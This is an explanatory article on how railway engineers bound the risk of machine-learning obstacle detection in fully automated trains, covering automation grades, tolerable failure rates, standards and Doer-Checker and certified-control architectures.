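# Safety architectures for machine learning in fully automated trains

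## Driverless trains and where machine learning enters

A fully automated train needs no driver or other staff on board to operate. Such trains have carried passengers for decades, mostly on metros and airport lines whose tracks are closed off from people and other traffic. An ordinary railway has level crossings, open platforms and fences that people climb, so a driverless train there also needs to detect what lies ahead. Cameras and laser scanners supply the raw data. The software that interprets it is usually a learned component, a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data, in most cases a neural network. Railway engineers have no accepted way of proving such a component safe by itself, but they can surround it with other parts that keep the train inside a safety envelope, the set of permitted states and commands.

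### Grades of automation

The international standard IEC 62290 defines five Grades of Automation (GoA), which *Synergies between road and rail transport* (Filip, 2022) summarises as follows. At GoA 0, the driver drives on sight and is responsible for everything. GoA 1 adds Automatic Train Protection (ATP), an independent safety function that brakes the train if it exceeds its permitted speed or distance. At GoA 2, Automatic Train Operation (ATO) accelerates the train, brakes it and stops it at stations, while the driver supervises from the cab. At GoA 3 there is no driver, but the train cannot run safely without an attendant on board, who may, for instance, be responsible for closing the doors. At GoA 4 the train operates by itself in all circumstances, including emergencies, and any staff on board are there for other purposes, such as customer service.

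ATP protects the train while ATO drives it. Railways build ATP to Safety Integrity Level (SIL) 4, the strictest of four grades for how dependable a safety function must be. In Europe, the usual ATP is the European Train Control System (ETCS). The operational requirements from the EU's railway agency (ERA, 2024) allow ATO to drive only where ETCS guarantees the safe movement of the train. If ATO commands too much speed, ATP applies the brakes, so a mistake in ATO need not be dangerous.

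But ATP works from a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a given point along a path that the signalling system has reserved. A movement authority does not ordinarily take account of obstacles such as a van stalled on a level crossing or a recently fallen tree.

European rules so far go up to GoA 2, for which the European Commission (2023) issued full specifications. ERA includes GoA 3 and 4 in its requirements only for information, and the automation of all the driver's functions is still in development. According to Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, a few projects have reached GoA 2, and higher grades first require standards that suit every type of line.

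### The driver's remaining work

Removing the driver from a GoA 2 train leaves several tasks unassigned, the largest of which is watching the track. *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025) describes a driver who monitors the danger zone in front of the train, predicts collisions and acts accordingly, and it describes this as the most challenging task on the way to GoA 3 and 4. According to the ERTMS Users Group's *Automatic Train Operation*, ATO depends on an on-board perception system once nobody in the cab supervises the track.

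Watching requires a lot of judgement, because a person beside the rails may be a track worker waiting for the train to pass or someone about to cross. Tagiew and colleagues filmed amateur actors at a test centre in Görlitz to give developers examples of the harder cases: people with and without warning jackets, an adult with a child, somebody lying on the tracks, and one person in a kangaroo costume. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (Bätz, Klasek and colleagues, 2026) adds other things to watch for: blocked tracks, passenger behaviour, signal aspects, and vegetation growing into the clearance gauge (the space that must stay free around a passing train).

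The driver also handles whatever goes wrong. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the human tasks that pass to the machine include detecting abnormal behaviour, reacting to unplanned events and dealing with the weather. A driver would probably hear or feel the train hit something and stop to find out what it was. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026) notes that a driverless train needs a technical system to detect the impact and determine the right response.

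### Closed metros and open lines

Barcelona and London began combining ATO with ATP on their underground lines in the early 1970s. Filip's examples of GoA 4 include the Lille metro of 1983, line 14 of the Paris metro and Rio Tinto's mining railway in Western Australia. All of these are separated lines. Bätz and colleagues explain that the system can safely assume the track is clear where restricted access and platform doors keep people out. Tagiew and colleagues liken such metros, including the Nuremberg U-Bahn, to horizontal lifts and say they need no person detection and therefore no onboard computer vision.

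Driverless metros are a much weaker precedent for trains on open lines, which lack the metros' protected environment. European law accepts three ways of showing that a new railway system is safe enough: following an established code of practice, comparing it with a similar system already in service, or estimating the risk explicitly. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, find no universal code of practice for safety-critical machine learning in any industry. They also judge that the metros are not similar enough for the comparison, because their environment is protected and only selected safety objectives carry over. This leaves explicit risk estimation as the way to show that such a train is safe enough.

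Filip explains the difference by distinguishing rule-based safety from managed safety. Rule-based safety comes from designers who anticipate hazards and write rules against them, while managed safety comes from skilled people who recognise a situation that no rule covers and react sensibly. Designers can foresee nearly everything on a closed metro, so safety there depends mostly on rules. They cannot do so on an open network, and when trains run there without staff, the technical system must also provide managed safety.

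Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues at the French railway safety authority write in *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications* that an automatic metro needs special equipment on the track as well as on the train, whereas an autonomous train is meant to run on existing tracks without modification. An operator could in principle fence a line and equip it like a metro, but that would give up much of the attraction of autonomous trains. On unmodified track, the train has to interpret even the lineside signals, which railways installed for people to read.

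### From sensor to brake

A driverless train stops for an obstacle in four stages. First, sensors collect data about the surroundings. *A GitOps-Driven Annotation Catalog for Fully Automatic Railway Operations* (2026) lists lidar (which measures distance with laser light), colour and infrared cameras, radar and satellite positioning as typical inputs. Perception then turns the data into a description of the scene, planning decides what the train should do, and the brakes carry out the decision.

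Learned components are used mainly for perception, which involves several tasks. RAIL-BENCH, the test suite of Bätz and colleagues, has separate challenges for finding the rails, detecting objects, marking vegetation, following objects over time and estimating the train's own motion from a single camera. Finding the rails makes it possible to distinguish a car on the track from one parked harmlessly ten metres to the side. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) write that results from road vehicles do not transfer directly to trains because obstacles must be associated with tracks and detection distances differ.

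Developers use machine learning to detect obstacles because nobody can write down what every obstacle looks like. A train cannot steer, so it has few possible reactions to an obstacle. Gleirscher and colleagues hold that engineers can use conventional methods to specify, build and certify both the reaction to an obstacle report and the switch to degraded modes when a sensor fails.

Boucault and colleagues describe a simplified case in which a camera feeds a subsystem with six possible outputs: no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock or smoke. "No obstacle" leaves the traction setting unchanged. A human, animal, tree or rock triggers emergency braking. Smoke makes the train run up to the maximum permitted speed, because the hazard is then fire. Safety therefore depends on whether the label triggers the right action, rather than on the accuracy of each label. Confusing a tree with a rock doesn't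 affect safety, because the train brakes for both. Mistaking a person for smoke would be about the worst possible error, because the train would not brake even if the braking rule were flawless.

A safe state is a condition in which the hazard is under control. On a railway that usually means a stopped train, but a train standing in smoke may not be safe. Signalling engineers have long been able to choose fail-safe designs, which go to the safe state after a fault, because a train, unlike an aircraft, can stop. The alternative is a fail-operational design, which keeps its essential function running after a fault.

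Fail-safe behaviour also depends on something detecting the fault, and this limit matters more for perception. A camera that goes dark is easy to notice, but a neural network that overlooks a person produces the same "clear track" output as it does on an empty line, so the miss triggers no reaction. The opposite error, a false alarm, stops the train unnecessarily. Although this error leads to the safe state, Thomas and Conrad list avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the typical safety goals.

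### How far ahead the train must see

A simple calculation shows how demanding the task is. Suppose that a passenger train brakes at a constant deceleration a of 0.9 m/s² and that the reaction time t, from the moment the obstacle becomes visible until the brakes take hold, is 2 seconds. From a speed v, the stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 120 km/h, or 33.3 m/s, the train travels 67 m before the brakes act and another 617 m while braking, about 684 m in all. At 40 km/h, it travels 22 m before the brakes act and 69 m while braking, about 91 m in all. The assumed values are realistic. The formula gives 484 m for 100 km/h, and *FRSign* (2020), a paper on a dataset of railway signals, reports that a ten-car passenger train needs about 500 m at that speed. However, the values assume good weather, and if slippery rails halved the deceleration, the stopping distance from 120 km/h would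 grow to about 1,300 m.

The braking part of the stopping distance rises with the square of the speed, so a train at a third of the speed needs much less than a third of the distance to stop. Tagiew and colleagues used a camera with 1,920 pixels across a field of view of 85.7 degrees. Ignoring lens distortion, a person 1.7 m tall fills about 19 pixels of image height at 91 m, the stopping distance from 40 km/h, and fewer than three at 684 m, the stopping distance from 120 km/h. They did not choose that camera for long range, and a narrower lens would do better. A detector that is adequate at 40 km/h may therefore be useless at 120 km/h, so any claim about its safety has to name an operational design domain, which is the line, speed, weather and light for which engineers design and approve the system.

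### Why the software methods fail on a neural network

Railway software in Europe follows the standard EN 50716, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023). Under it, developers break system requirements down into software requirements, then into an architecture, components and finally code, and they verify each step. This works well for a rule such as "brake if the speed exceeds the limit by 5 km/h", because an assessor can find the lines that implement the rule, read them for mistakes and see the tests that exercise them.

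In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) identified three places where this kind of method fails when applied to a neural network in aviation software. Thomas and Conrad apply the same analysis to trains.

CENELEC mandates traceability at SIL 3 and 4, meaning that each requirement must be linked to the code that fulfils it. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that a training algorithm adjusts automatically. Nobody can identify which weights implement a requirement such as "detect a person lying across the rails".

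Testers measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run, because untested code may hide unintended behaviour. At SIL 3 and 4, they should measure coverage of branches, conditions, data flows or paths as well as statements. But a neural network's code is little more than multiplication and addition, repeated in the same order whatever the picture shows. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage. A tester could therefore meet the criterion with one photograph of an empty track, without testing whether the network detects people.

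The third problem is verification. Human reviewers check conventional requirements and code for accuracy and consistency by reading them, but they cannot read a trained network that way. Tests on data that the network has not seen provide some evidence, but its value depends on whether the data resemble reality. CENELEC lists four challenges that it is not yet confident anyone can solve. One is ensuring that training data are complete, and another is that small changes to an image can completely change how a network classifies it.

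CENELEC rates machine learning "Not Recommended" from SIL 1 to SIL 4, so developers may still use it but must record their reasons. A draft amendment, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), adds guidance on artificial intelligence but no new technical requirements. *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), a notice from the Estonian standards body EVS, attributes the absence of new requirements to a lack of mature standards for verifying such systems in safety-critical fields.

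The methods also fail gradually as the software becomes more critical. Dmitriev and colleagues found that a network could meet every objective for aviation software of low criticality, where developers need not trace or verify the most detailed requirements. For railways, Thomas and Conrad favour dividing the operational design domain into many narrow situations, each with its own requirements, training data and tests. They expect this to bring a learned component roughly to basic integrity, the EN 50716 level below SIL 1, or perhaps to SIL 1. Proposed levels for obstacle detection go as high as SIL 3.

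### Six designs

The architecture around the learned component has to make up the difference. There are six main designs:

- In a Doer-Checker design, a learned component proposes a result or command, and a simpler component that engineers can verify conventionally accepts or rejects it.
- A Simplex design pairs an advanced controller with a simple, verified one, which takes over when the train is about to leave its safety envelope.
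- Runtime monitoring checks the learned component in service for signs that its output is unreliable, such as an out-of-distribution input, meaning sensor data unlike the data used in training.
- Failover hands the train to a backup channel or a remote driver, or brings it to a stop, once the main system can no longer drive.
- Two-out-of-two (2oo2) detection runs two channels, each a complete path from sensor to result, and a simple voter passes on "clear track" only if both channels agree on it.
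- Fusion of outputs merges the results of several detectors into one estimate, so that radar, for example, can compensate for a camera in fog.

These designs serve different purposes. Two-out-of-two detection and fusion are used to find the obstacle, while Doer-Checker and Simplex govern which results or commands take effect. Monitoring determines when to stop relying on the learned component, and failover determines what the train does after that. One train can use several of these designs together. For example, Gleirscher and colleagues build an obstacle detector from three modules, each with two channels and a voter, and fuse the modules' results through a further voter.

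## How much safety obstacle detection must provide

Engineers need to know how often a learned obstacle detector can be allowed to fail before they can choose an architecture for it. The European railway standards give no such figure for driverless trains. Researchers have proposed several, but they are hard to compare because some are expressed as failures per hour and others as failures per obstacle.

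### Three ways to accept a risk

Tagiew and Balaji (2025) write in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* that European law treats an on-board vision system as signalling equipment. It therefore falls under Implementing Regulation 402/2013, which allows an applicant to justify a risk with a code of practice, a reference system, an explicit risk estimation or a combination of these. No code of practice covers safety-critical machine learning, but Thomas and Conrad think that some existing railway rules could support an explicit risk estimation.

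A reference system must have proved acceptably safe in service, and it must resemble the new system in its functions and interfaces, operating conditions and environment. Driverless metros do not meet the environment condition because their tracks are closed.

Tagiew and Balaji, who work at a research centre within Germany's Federal Railway Authority but do not speak for it, favour using the human driver as the reference. They note that the regulation requires functions and interfaces to be similar, not identical, and that experts broadly accept a colour camera as similar to the human eye. A detector that relies on lidar or radar has a different input, so its developer would have to show in another way that it is at least as safe as the driver. Both cases require measuring how well drivers detect obstacles.

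### How well drivers detect obstacles

Railways record collisions but rarely record the obstacles for which a driver stopped in time, so researchers cannot directly count the share of collisions that drivers avoid. Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing Railway Accidents*, estimated it indirectly. They assumed that drivers can never stop in time at night, when headlights reach only 100 to 150 m, or on curves, which hide obstacles. Every obstacle in those conditions would then cause a collision, so the collision rate would equal the rate at which obstacles occur. If obstacles are equally common by day on straight track, a lower collision rate there must be due to drivers stopping in time.

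A European railway operator supplied records of 921 accidents in one region since January 2022, of which 611 were usable. Trains did 41.55% of their running by day on straight track, but only 33.72% of the accidents happened there. The share of collisions that drivers avoid in good visibility is therefore

1 − (33.72 / 41.55) / (66.28 / 58.45) = 28.4%

The 95% confidence interval runs from 15.7% to 39.8%. Over all conditions, the share falls to 11.8%. Thomas and Conrad cite this result when they write that drivers can avoid only about 30% of collisions even in good visibility.

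The estimate is probably right that drivers often cannot stop in time, but the exact figure is uncertain. Lahneche and colleagues chose a radius of 10 km as their threshold for a curve. At that radius, the straight line from the cab to a point 500 m ahead is at most about 3 m from the track, so a driver may well see an obstacle there. If drivers avoid some collisions in curves or at night, obstacles are more common than in the calculation, and drivers' true success rate in good visibility is higher than 28%.

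The calculation could also err in the other direction. The operator's categories include collisions with wild animals, and if more animals cross the track at night, the calculation overstates how many daytime collisions drivers prevent, because fewer would have happened anyway. Relative to the amount of running, accidents in curves were about 17% more frequent at night than by day. The two rates should be equal if all the assumptions hold, although the sample is small enough for chance to explain the gap. Four of the six authors also work for Futurail, a company that develops driverless train technology and would benefit from a low benchmark.

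Measurements of how far drivers can see support the general finding. In German field experiments that Tagiew and Balaji cite, drivers noticed a person without a safety jacket at a median distance of 240 m by day and less than 60 m at night. In Russian trials in very clear weather, the mean distance was 323 m for an adult-sized target and 186 m for a child-sized one. With a deceleration of 0.9 m/s² and a reaction time of 2 seconds, a train can stop within 240 m only if it is travelling at about 69 km/h or less, and within 60 m only at about 31 km/h or less. Drivers of faster trains will therefore often see a person too late to stop, however attentive they are.

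Tagiew and Balaji also published 711 measurements from two simulator studies, one with 25 qualified drivers and the other with 18. Orange or brown cubes, 90 or 180 cm across, appeared about 800 m ahead of trains running at 40, 100 or 160 km/h, and the drivers sounded the horn when they saw one. The dataset gives reaction times and distances for each speed, cube size and contrast, but its cleaned version does not show how many cubes the drivers overlooked, the number that matters most for a safety target. Obstacles are much rarer in real service than in a simulator, so the drivers may have been unusually alert.

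The driver is thus a legally valid reference, but driver performance has so far been a poor basis for numerical requirements. If the 28% estimate is about right, a detector could match the driver and still fail to prevent most collisions. Thomas and Conrad conclude that the industry needs to rethink how it uses driver performance as a benchmark. A German standards group has been working on DIN SPEC 91516, a specification of human performance meant to help set requirements for AI in train operation.

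### Proposed targets

In explicit risk estimation, engineers define the hazard, here a missed obstacle, then estimate how severe the resulting accidents would be and how often something else would prevent them. From this they derive a tolerable hazard rate, the highest accepted frequency of a dangerous failure per hour of operation. Railway standards link these rates to the four SILs: below 10⁻⁵ per hour for SIL 1, 10⁻⁶ for SIL 2, 10⁻⁷ for SIL 3 and 10⁻⁸ for SIL 4.

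For freight trains running at up to 120 km/h, Gleirscher and colleagues adopt a rate of one dangerous miss in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour) and calculate that a detector with redundant channels can achieve it. They take the figure from earlier work by Rangra and colleagues. They justify SIL 3 by arguing that a freight train hitting an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would. This is reasonable for the people on board, but a track worker is in just as much danger from a freight train.

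A 2023 report by Braband and colleagues for the German research project ATO-RISK sets separate safety integrity levels (SILs) for selected driving functions. According to Thomas and Conrad, these levels start at SIL 1 and reach SIL 3 only in exceptional cases. Gleirscher and colleagues cite the same project to support their own target, but add that a lower level might be enough under technical and operational conditions the project describes. SIL 3 therefore looks more like an upper limit for obstacle detection than a typical requirement.

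The German project safe.trAIn, which studied machine learning for driverless trains, extended the work of Braband and colleagues and settled on a 1% probability of failure on demand. This is the chance that a safety function fails when it is needed, so the detector may miss one dangerous obstacle in a hundred. The 1% is a probability per demand and cannot be compared directly with a rate of one failure in ten million hours, though it may seem far too lenient beside it.

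### Failures per obstacle and failures per hour

Signalling engineers count failures per hour because ATP and similar functions protect the train all the time. An obstacle detector also runs all the time, but a miss is dangerous only when there is something to hit. The two measures are connected by how often that happens:

hazard rate = demands per hour × probability of failure on demand

A demand is an encounter with a dangerous obstacle. If we assume that a train meets one every 10,000 hours of running, there are 10⁻⁴ demands per hour. A detector that misses 1% of them has a hazard rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. To reach 10⁻⁷ per hour, it could miss only 0.1%.

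The result depends heavily on the assumed number of obstacles:

| One dangerous obstacle per | Hazard rate with 1% misses | Misses allowed for 10⁻⁷ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 train-hours | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 0.01% |
| 10,000 train-hours | 10⁻⁶ per hour | 0.1% |
| 100,000 train-hours | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 1% |

The safe.trAIn target and the one from Gleirscher and colleagues could therefore be equivalent on a quiet, well-fenced line but differ by a factor of 100 on a line with many level crossings and trespassers. Anyone who proposes an hourly target for a learned component needs to state the obstacle frequency it assumes, but reliable figures are scarce because railways seldom record near misses.

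A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would meet 500 dangerous obstacles a year at the middle rate in the table. It would miss five of them a year with a 1% failure probability, and one every two years with 0.1%. If human drivers avoid only 11.8% of collisions, the same fleet with drivers would hit about 440 obstacles a year, so even the 1% target is far stricter than present practice.

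However, this comparison makes the detector look more effective than it would be, because the 440 collisions include obstacles that no system on the train could have seen in time, such as a car around a bend or a person who steps out at the last moment. A target of 1% is meaningful only if it specifies which obstacles count as demands, for example those of a given size that are visible from further away than the stopping distance.

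Confusion over units also affects the human benchmark. Thomas and Conrad report that simple approaches start from a human error probability of 10⁻³ per hour and lead to demanding targets for perception. But one dangerous error per 1,000 hours is a hundred times the SIL 1 limit, so the figure is demanding only if it means one error per 1,000 obstacles. At the middle rate in the table, that gives 10⁻⁷ dangerous errors per hour.

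### How existing barriers lower the target

A railway already has many protections that do not depend on ATO. *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Foreste and Viacava, 2025), published by Europe's Rail, analyses how much they help. Foreste and Viacava completed it in December 2025 with contributors from several railways and manufacturers. They examined three ATO modules for GoA 3 and 4: one that drives the train, one that decides how to react to events, and a repository that holds data.

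They first gave each function a tolerable failure rate as if nothing else protected the train, based on the severity of the possible accident. Then they looked for barriers outside ATO that could prevent the accident or make it less severe, and relaxed the rate accordingly. For example, if a function would need a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour without protection, 10⁻⁷ is enough when an independent barrier prevents 99 of every 100 resulting accidents. ATP is a complete barrier against overspeeding.

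This reduction is valid only if the barrier is present and independent of ATO. Foreste and Viacava therefore make the barriers conditions that the rest of the railway must fulfil. They also had to reassess protections designed for trains with drivers. They assume, among other things, that driverless trains run only under ETCS, in either full supervision or on-sight mode.

The horn illustrates how the requirements interact. The reaction module needs information about whether the horn has sounded, so the analysis assumes that the train's horn monitoring has a dangerous failure less than once in a million hours. Adding a microphone to detect the horn could make this requirement less strict. If the train also had another suitable reaction, such as braking, the monitoring might not need a safety requirement.

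Barriers are not always enough, even for conventional software. The design specification assumed that the driving module needed only basic integrity, the level below SIL 1, partly so that the module could also run on GoA 2 trains. Foreste and Viacava could not confirm that this level was enough and suggest that the design may have to change.

They left perception to a separate analysis in the same project, but warn that detection and reaction are hard to separate because the reaction module acts on information from perception. If the tolerable rate of hitting an obstacle is 10⁻⁷ per hour, for instance, that rate has to include collisions caused by wrong reactions as well as by missed obstacles.

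Perception also benefits less from existing barriers, because ATP does not react to obstacles. The remaining barriers, such as fences and obstacle detectors at level crossings, mostly keep obstacles off the track or report them from the lineside. Under the formula, if a fence halves the number of obstacles, the detector can miss twice the share of them. Lower speed also helps, because it shortens the distance at which the detector must work.

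### What standards and regulators require

Three European standards cover most of the safety work on railway control systems. EN 50126 covers safety management over a system's whole life, including the three ways of accepting a risk. EN 50129 covers the safety of electronic signalling systems, and EN 50716 covers software. Gleirscher and colleagues found in 2023 that this family of standards did not cover functions that depend on machine learning, or GoA 3 and 4. EN 50716, published later that year, advises against machine learning at every SIL. Thomas and Conrad note that it also gives assessors no guidance on how to certify machine learning.

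Gleirscher and colleagues instead use ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. It gives guidance on how to argue that a learned function is safe, including how to choose training and validation data. But it sets no numerical targets, so an applicant has to derive the tolerable hazard rate separately.

The French railway safety authority has described what it would want to see. Boucault and colleagues start from the principle that a new system must not lower the overall safety of the railway. The authority approves a whole vehicle or fixed installation, never a neural network by itself, and the applicant must explain how the vehicle uses the network's output. They then set out four requirements:

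- The developer must determine how accurate the learned component is within a defined area of use, and demonstrate it.
- Someone must monitor that accuracy in service, because sensors age, windscreens change tint and railways install new types of signal lamp.
- After an accident, investigators must be able to reproduce what the component did, using the same version of it and a recording of its input.
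- Staff must have the skills and tools to judge its output critically.

Boucault and colleagues leave many questions open. One is whether developers must freeze the network before it enters service, since a network that kept learning would be hard to restore to its state at the time of an accident. Another is how many tests are enough, for which basic statistics gives a minimum. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses no more than 1% of obstacles, testers need about 300 independent trials without a miss. For 0.1%, they need about 3,000.

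At one obstacle per 10,000 train-hours, a train would need 3 million hours of normal service to encounter 300 obstacles and 30 million to encounter 3,000. Developers therefore have to stage or simulate most encounters. The trials must also be independent and representative, and 300 photographs of one person on a sunny afternoon would not meet either requirement. Boucault and colleagues ask how to demonstrate that training data represent the real conditions of use, and the same difficulty applies to test data.

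Britain's railway regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, is adapting its existing rules rather than creating special ones for AI, according to its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026). Railway companies are to manage AI's risks within their ordinary safety management systems. In *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI in rail* (2026), the regulator promised a digital safety strategy by the end of September. By the end of December, it plans to update its guidance on how British safety law and the common method for assessing risk apply to AI. It will also consider regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try new approaches for a limited time under supervision.

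The plan gives no failure rate for obstacle detection. The trial projects it names concern asset management, timetabling and network operations, so they are unlikely to produce one. A company wanting to run a driverless train on an open British line would still have to derive its own target and persuade the regulator to accept it.

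## The Doer-Checker design

A Doer-Checker design splits a safety-related function between two components. The doer does the complicated work, such as driving the train or interpreting a camera image, and proposes a command or result. The checker tests each proposal against fixed safety rules, then lets it through or blocks it and brings the system to a safe state. Engineers verify the checker as strictly as the hazard requires, so the doer can be a learned component that nobody could verify to that level.

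### Origins of the pattern

The pattern is older than machine learning in vehicles. Koopman's *Monitor Actuator Pair Design Pattern* (2014) describes it under an earlier name and cites aviation and car-industry guidelines from the 1990s. In its example of an electronic throttle, one processor uses the accelerator pedal's position to calculate how far to open the throttle. A second processor also reads the pedals and resets the first if the result is unreasonable, such as a wide-open throttle while the driver is braking. The second processor can be simpler because it only has to recognise an unreasonable throttle position.

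*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) proposed the same arrangement for autonomous vehicles, to separate the most complex functions from simpler safety functions. Koopman was still teaching it in 2025, in the university lecture *Safety Architecture & Redundancy Patterns*.

The doer may have low integrity because a dangerous command takes effect only if the doer proposes it and the checker also lets it through:

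hazard rate = unsafe proposals per hour × share that the checker lets through

Suppose a learned driving function commands a dangerous speed once in 100 hours and the checker lets through one such command in a million. The hazard rate is then 10⁻⁸ per hour, the limit for SIL 4. Without the checker, the learned function would have to meet that limit on its own. Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the checker is no more likely to fail when the learned function is wrong than at other times.

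### What the checker needs

Designers usually isolate the doer from the checker so that they don't fail together. Koopman requires the checker to run on separate hardware, so that a crash in the doer cannot also crash the checker. The two can also fail together if they read their sensors through the same converter chip, because one fault in that chip can give both the same wrong value.

The checker must also be able to act without the doer's help. In the throttle example, it should reset the other processor through a hardware line, because a faulty processor may not respond to a request to reset itself. *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) warns against letting the doer overrule the checker, which designers are tempted to do when the checker keeps stopping the vehicle unnecessarily. A faulty doer could then mark a dangerous command as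 safe, so the doer would have to meet the same safety standard as the checker.

Finally, the check must cover everything that matters for safety. If the checker tests speed but not whether the doors are closed, door safety still depends on the doer. A common shortcut is to check only for a heartbeat, a regular signal meant to show that the doer is running. This is not enough, because a timer can keep sending the signal after most of the doer's software has crashed, and even a fully working doer can produce a dangerous command.

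Koopman and colleagues suggest finding such gaps by imagining that the doer is malicious, knows every detail of the design and tries to cause the worst possible accident. If the doer could succeed, it is safety-relevant and needs correspondingly high integrity. The assumption is reasonable even though the doer has no intentions, because engineers cannot predict how a neural network will fail and so have little basis for ruling out the worst case.

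A simple checker is usually stricter than necessary. For example, it might use a larger safety margin around obstacles because that margin is easier to calculate, and so keep a vehicle out of a narrow alley that the vehicle could safely enter. On a railway, a checker could assume slippery rails in all weather, which would be easy to verify but would slow trains on dry days. A checker that accounted for the weather would recover some of that time, but engineers would have more to verify.

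### ATO as the doer and ATP as the checker

ATO and ATP already form a Doer-Checker pair on railways. Peleska, Haxthausen and Lecomte (2022), in *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, extended this pair into a design for a GoA 4 train on an open line. In what they call a thought experiment, they specified the design and asked whether assessors could approve it, but did not build it.

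ATO is the doer and may use machine learning, for example to save energy through efficient acceleration and braking. It can have a lower SIL because ATP, at SIL 4, limits what it can do. The central part of ATP is a module called the kernel, which contains no learned component and whose behaviour engineers specify completely before approval. It supervises the train's speed as follows:

1. Odometry, which measures the distance the train has travelled, and balises, which are transponders on the track, provide the train's position.
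2. The signalling system sends the movement authority and the permitted speeds by radio.
3. The kernel calculates where the train would stop from its current position and speed, for each type of brake.
4. If the train is too fast or would run past the end of its authority, the kernel applies the service brakes, or the emergency brakes if the service brakes are not enough.
5. The command reaches the brakes through the train's interface unit, so ATO cannot block it.

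Peleska and colleagues leave the calculation to established braking models, but the simple formula for stopping distance shows the principle. Solved for speed, it gives the highest speed v from which the train can still stop within a remaining distance s:

v = √(a²t² + 2as) − at

With a deceleration a of 0.9 m/s² and a reaction time t of 2 seconds, the limit is 102 km/h at 500 m from the end of the authority, 62 km/h at 200 m and 42 km/h at 100 m. These speeds form the braking curve when plotted against distance. A train travelling at 70 km/h with 200 m left is above the curve, so ATP applies the brakes regardless of what ATO commands. Real braking models also include details such as gradients and safety margins.

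This check is sufficient for speed because it uses only measurements and values from the signalling system, so it does not depend on interpreting images.

Peleska and colleagues then examined how assessors might approve the whole design. They judged that existing European standards cover the conventional parts, including planning and braking. For the learned parts, they used the American standard UL 4600. It requires the developer to identify the hazards of automation, describe the operational design domain and show how each stage from sensor to brake contributes to the hazards. They identified five hazards that the design must control: an undetected obstacle, a wrong position, passengers still at the doors, a missed restrictive signal and an unnoticed malfunction.

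For perception, the developer would have to show that misses and false alarms are both rare enough, that the network responds to the obstacle itself and not to something else in the image, and that small changes to the image do not change the network's output.

Peleska and colleagues concluded that freight and metro trains of this design could be certified, but high-speed passenger trains could not, because the experimental evidence for obstacle detection only covered speeds up to 120 km/h. This conclusion means only that someone could assemble a convincing safety case, and the argument for it contains no failure rates. Gleirscher and colleagues supplied some a year later. Peleska and colleagues also set aside the module that monitors the train's own condition, because it is unclear how to specify what performance is good enough.

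### A checker that needs perception

ATP can verify a speed, but not whether the track is clear. If only ATO had obstacle detection, only ATO could stop the train for an obstacle, and the design would fail the malicious-doer test. Peleska and colleagues therefore connect obstacle detection to the kernel, which receives the distance to any obstacle on the train's own track. If the obstacle is far away, the kernel slows the train with the service brakes to give the obstacle time to move, and stops the train if it does not. If the obstacle is too close for the service brakes, the kernel uses the emergency brakes.

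For example, suppose the service brakes achieve 0.6 m/s² and the emergency brakes 0.9 m/s², again with a reaction time of 2 seconds. A train at 80 km/h then needs 456 m to stop with the service brakes and 319 m with the emergency brakes. An obstacle at 400 m therefore requires emergency braking, but the rule doesn't help if the detector misses the obstacle.

The learned component has thus moved from the doer into the checker. Peleska and colleagues require SIL 4 there, although Thomas and Conrad expect such a component to reach SIL 1 at best. Peleska and colleagues rely on two independent channels and a voter to reach SIL 4. Their slides from October 2022, *Standardisation Consideration for Autonomous Train Control*, add that a freight train needs machine learning only for obstacle detection if the line sends signal information to the train electronically. The train then doesn't have to read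 lineside signals from images, but it still has to detect obstacles, which is the hardest task.

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) rejects the idea of giving a car's checker a simpler perception system of its own. It argues that a checker should be verifiable, tolerant (it intervenes only when necessary) and sensitive (it prevents accidents across a wide range of normal conditions), and that a checker with its own perception cannot be all three.

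Falling snow makes a simple checker hard to design. A checker could brake when more than 10% of lidar points are closer than the stopping distance, but it would miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer points than that. With a much lower threshold, it would detect the motorcycle but also brake for snowflakes. Software that reliably distinguishes the two is much harder to verify. Braking for snow is less dangerous for a train than for a car on a motorway, so a railway could accept a checker that brakes more readily, as long as the service remains usable.

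### Evidence from the doer

In certified control, an alternative proposed by Jackson and colleagues, the doer must submit a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate contains selected sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe. The checker examines the certificate without interpreting the scene for itself. This design takes advantage of the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. The doer can use any algorithm, including a neural network, to select the evidence.

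Their main example is a lidar certificate for continuing straight ahead. A lidar point is direct physical evidence, because the laser beam must have travelled to that point without hitting anything on the way. The doer removes the reflections from snowflakes and submits the remaining points, arranged in horizontal rows. The checker tests three properties:

- Distance: every point is at least as far away as the stopping distance.
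- Spread: the points extend across the whole width and height of the lane.
- Density: the gaps between neighbouring points, and between rows, are no larger than a set maximum.

If all three hold, no obstacle wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance, because at least one beam would have hit it and returned a shorter distance. If the doer mistakes an obstacle's points for snow and removes them, it leaves a hole in the pattern, and the certificate fails the density test.

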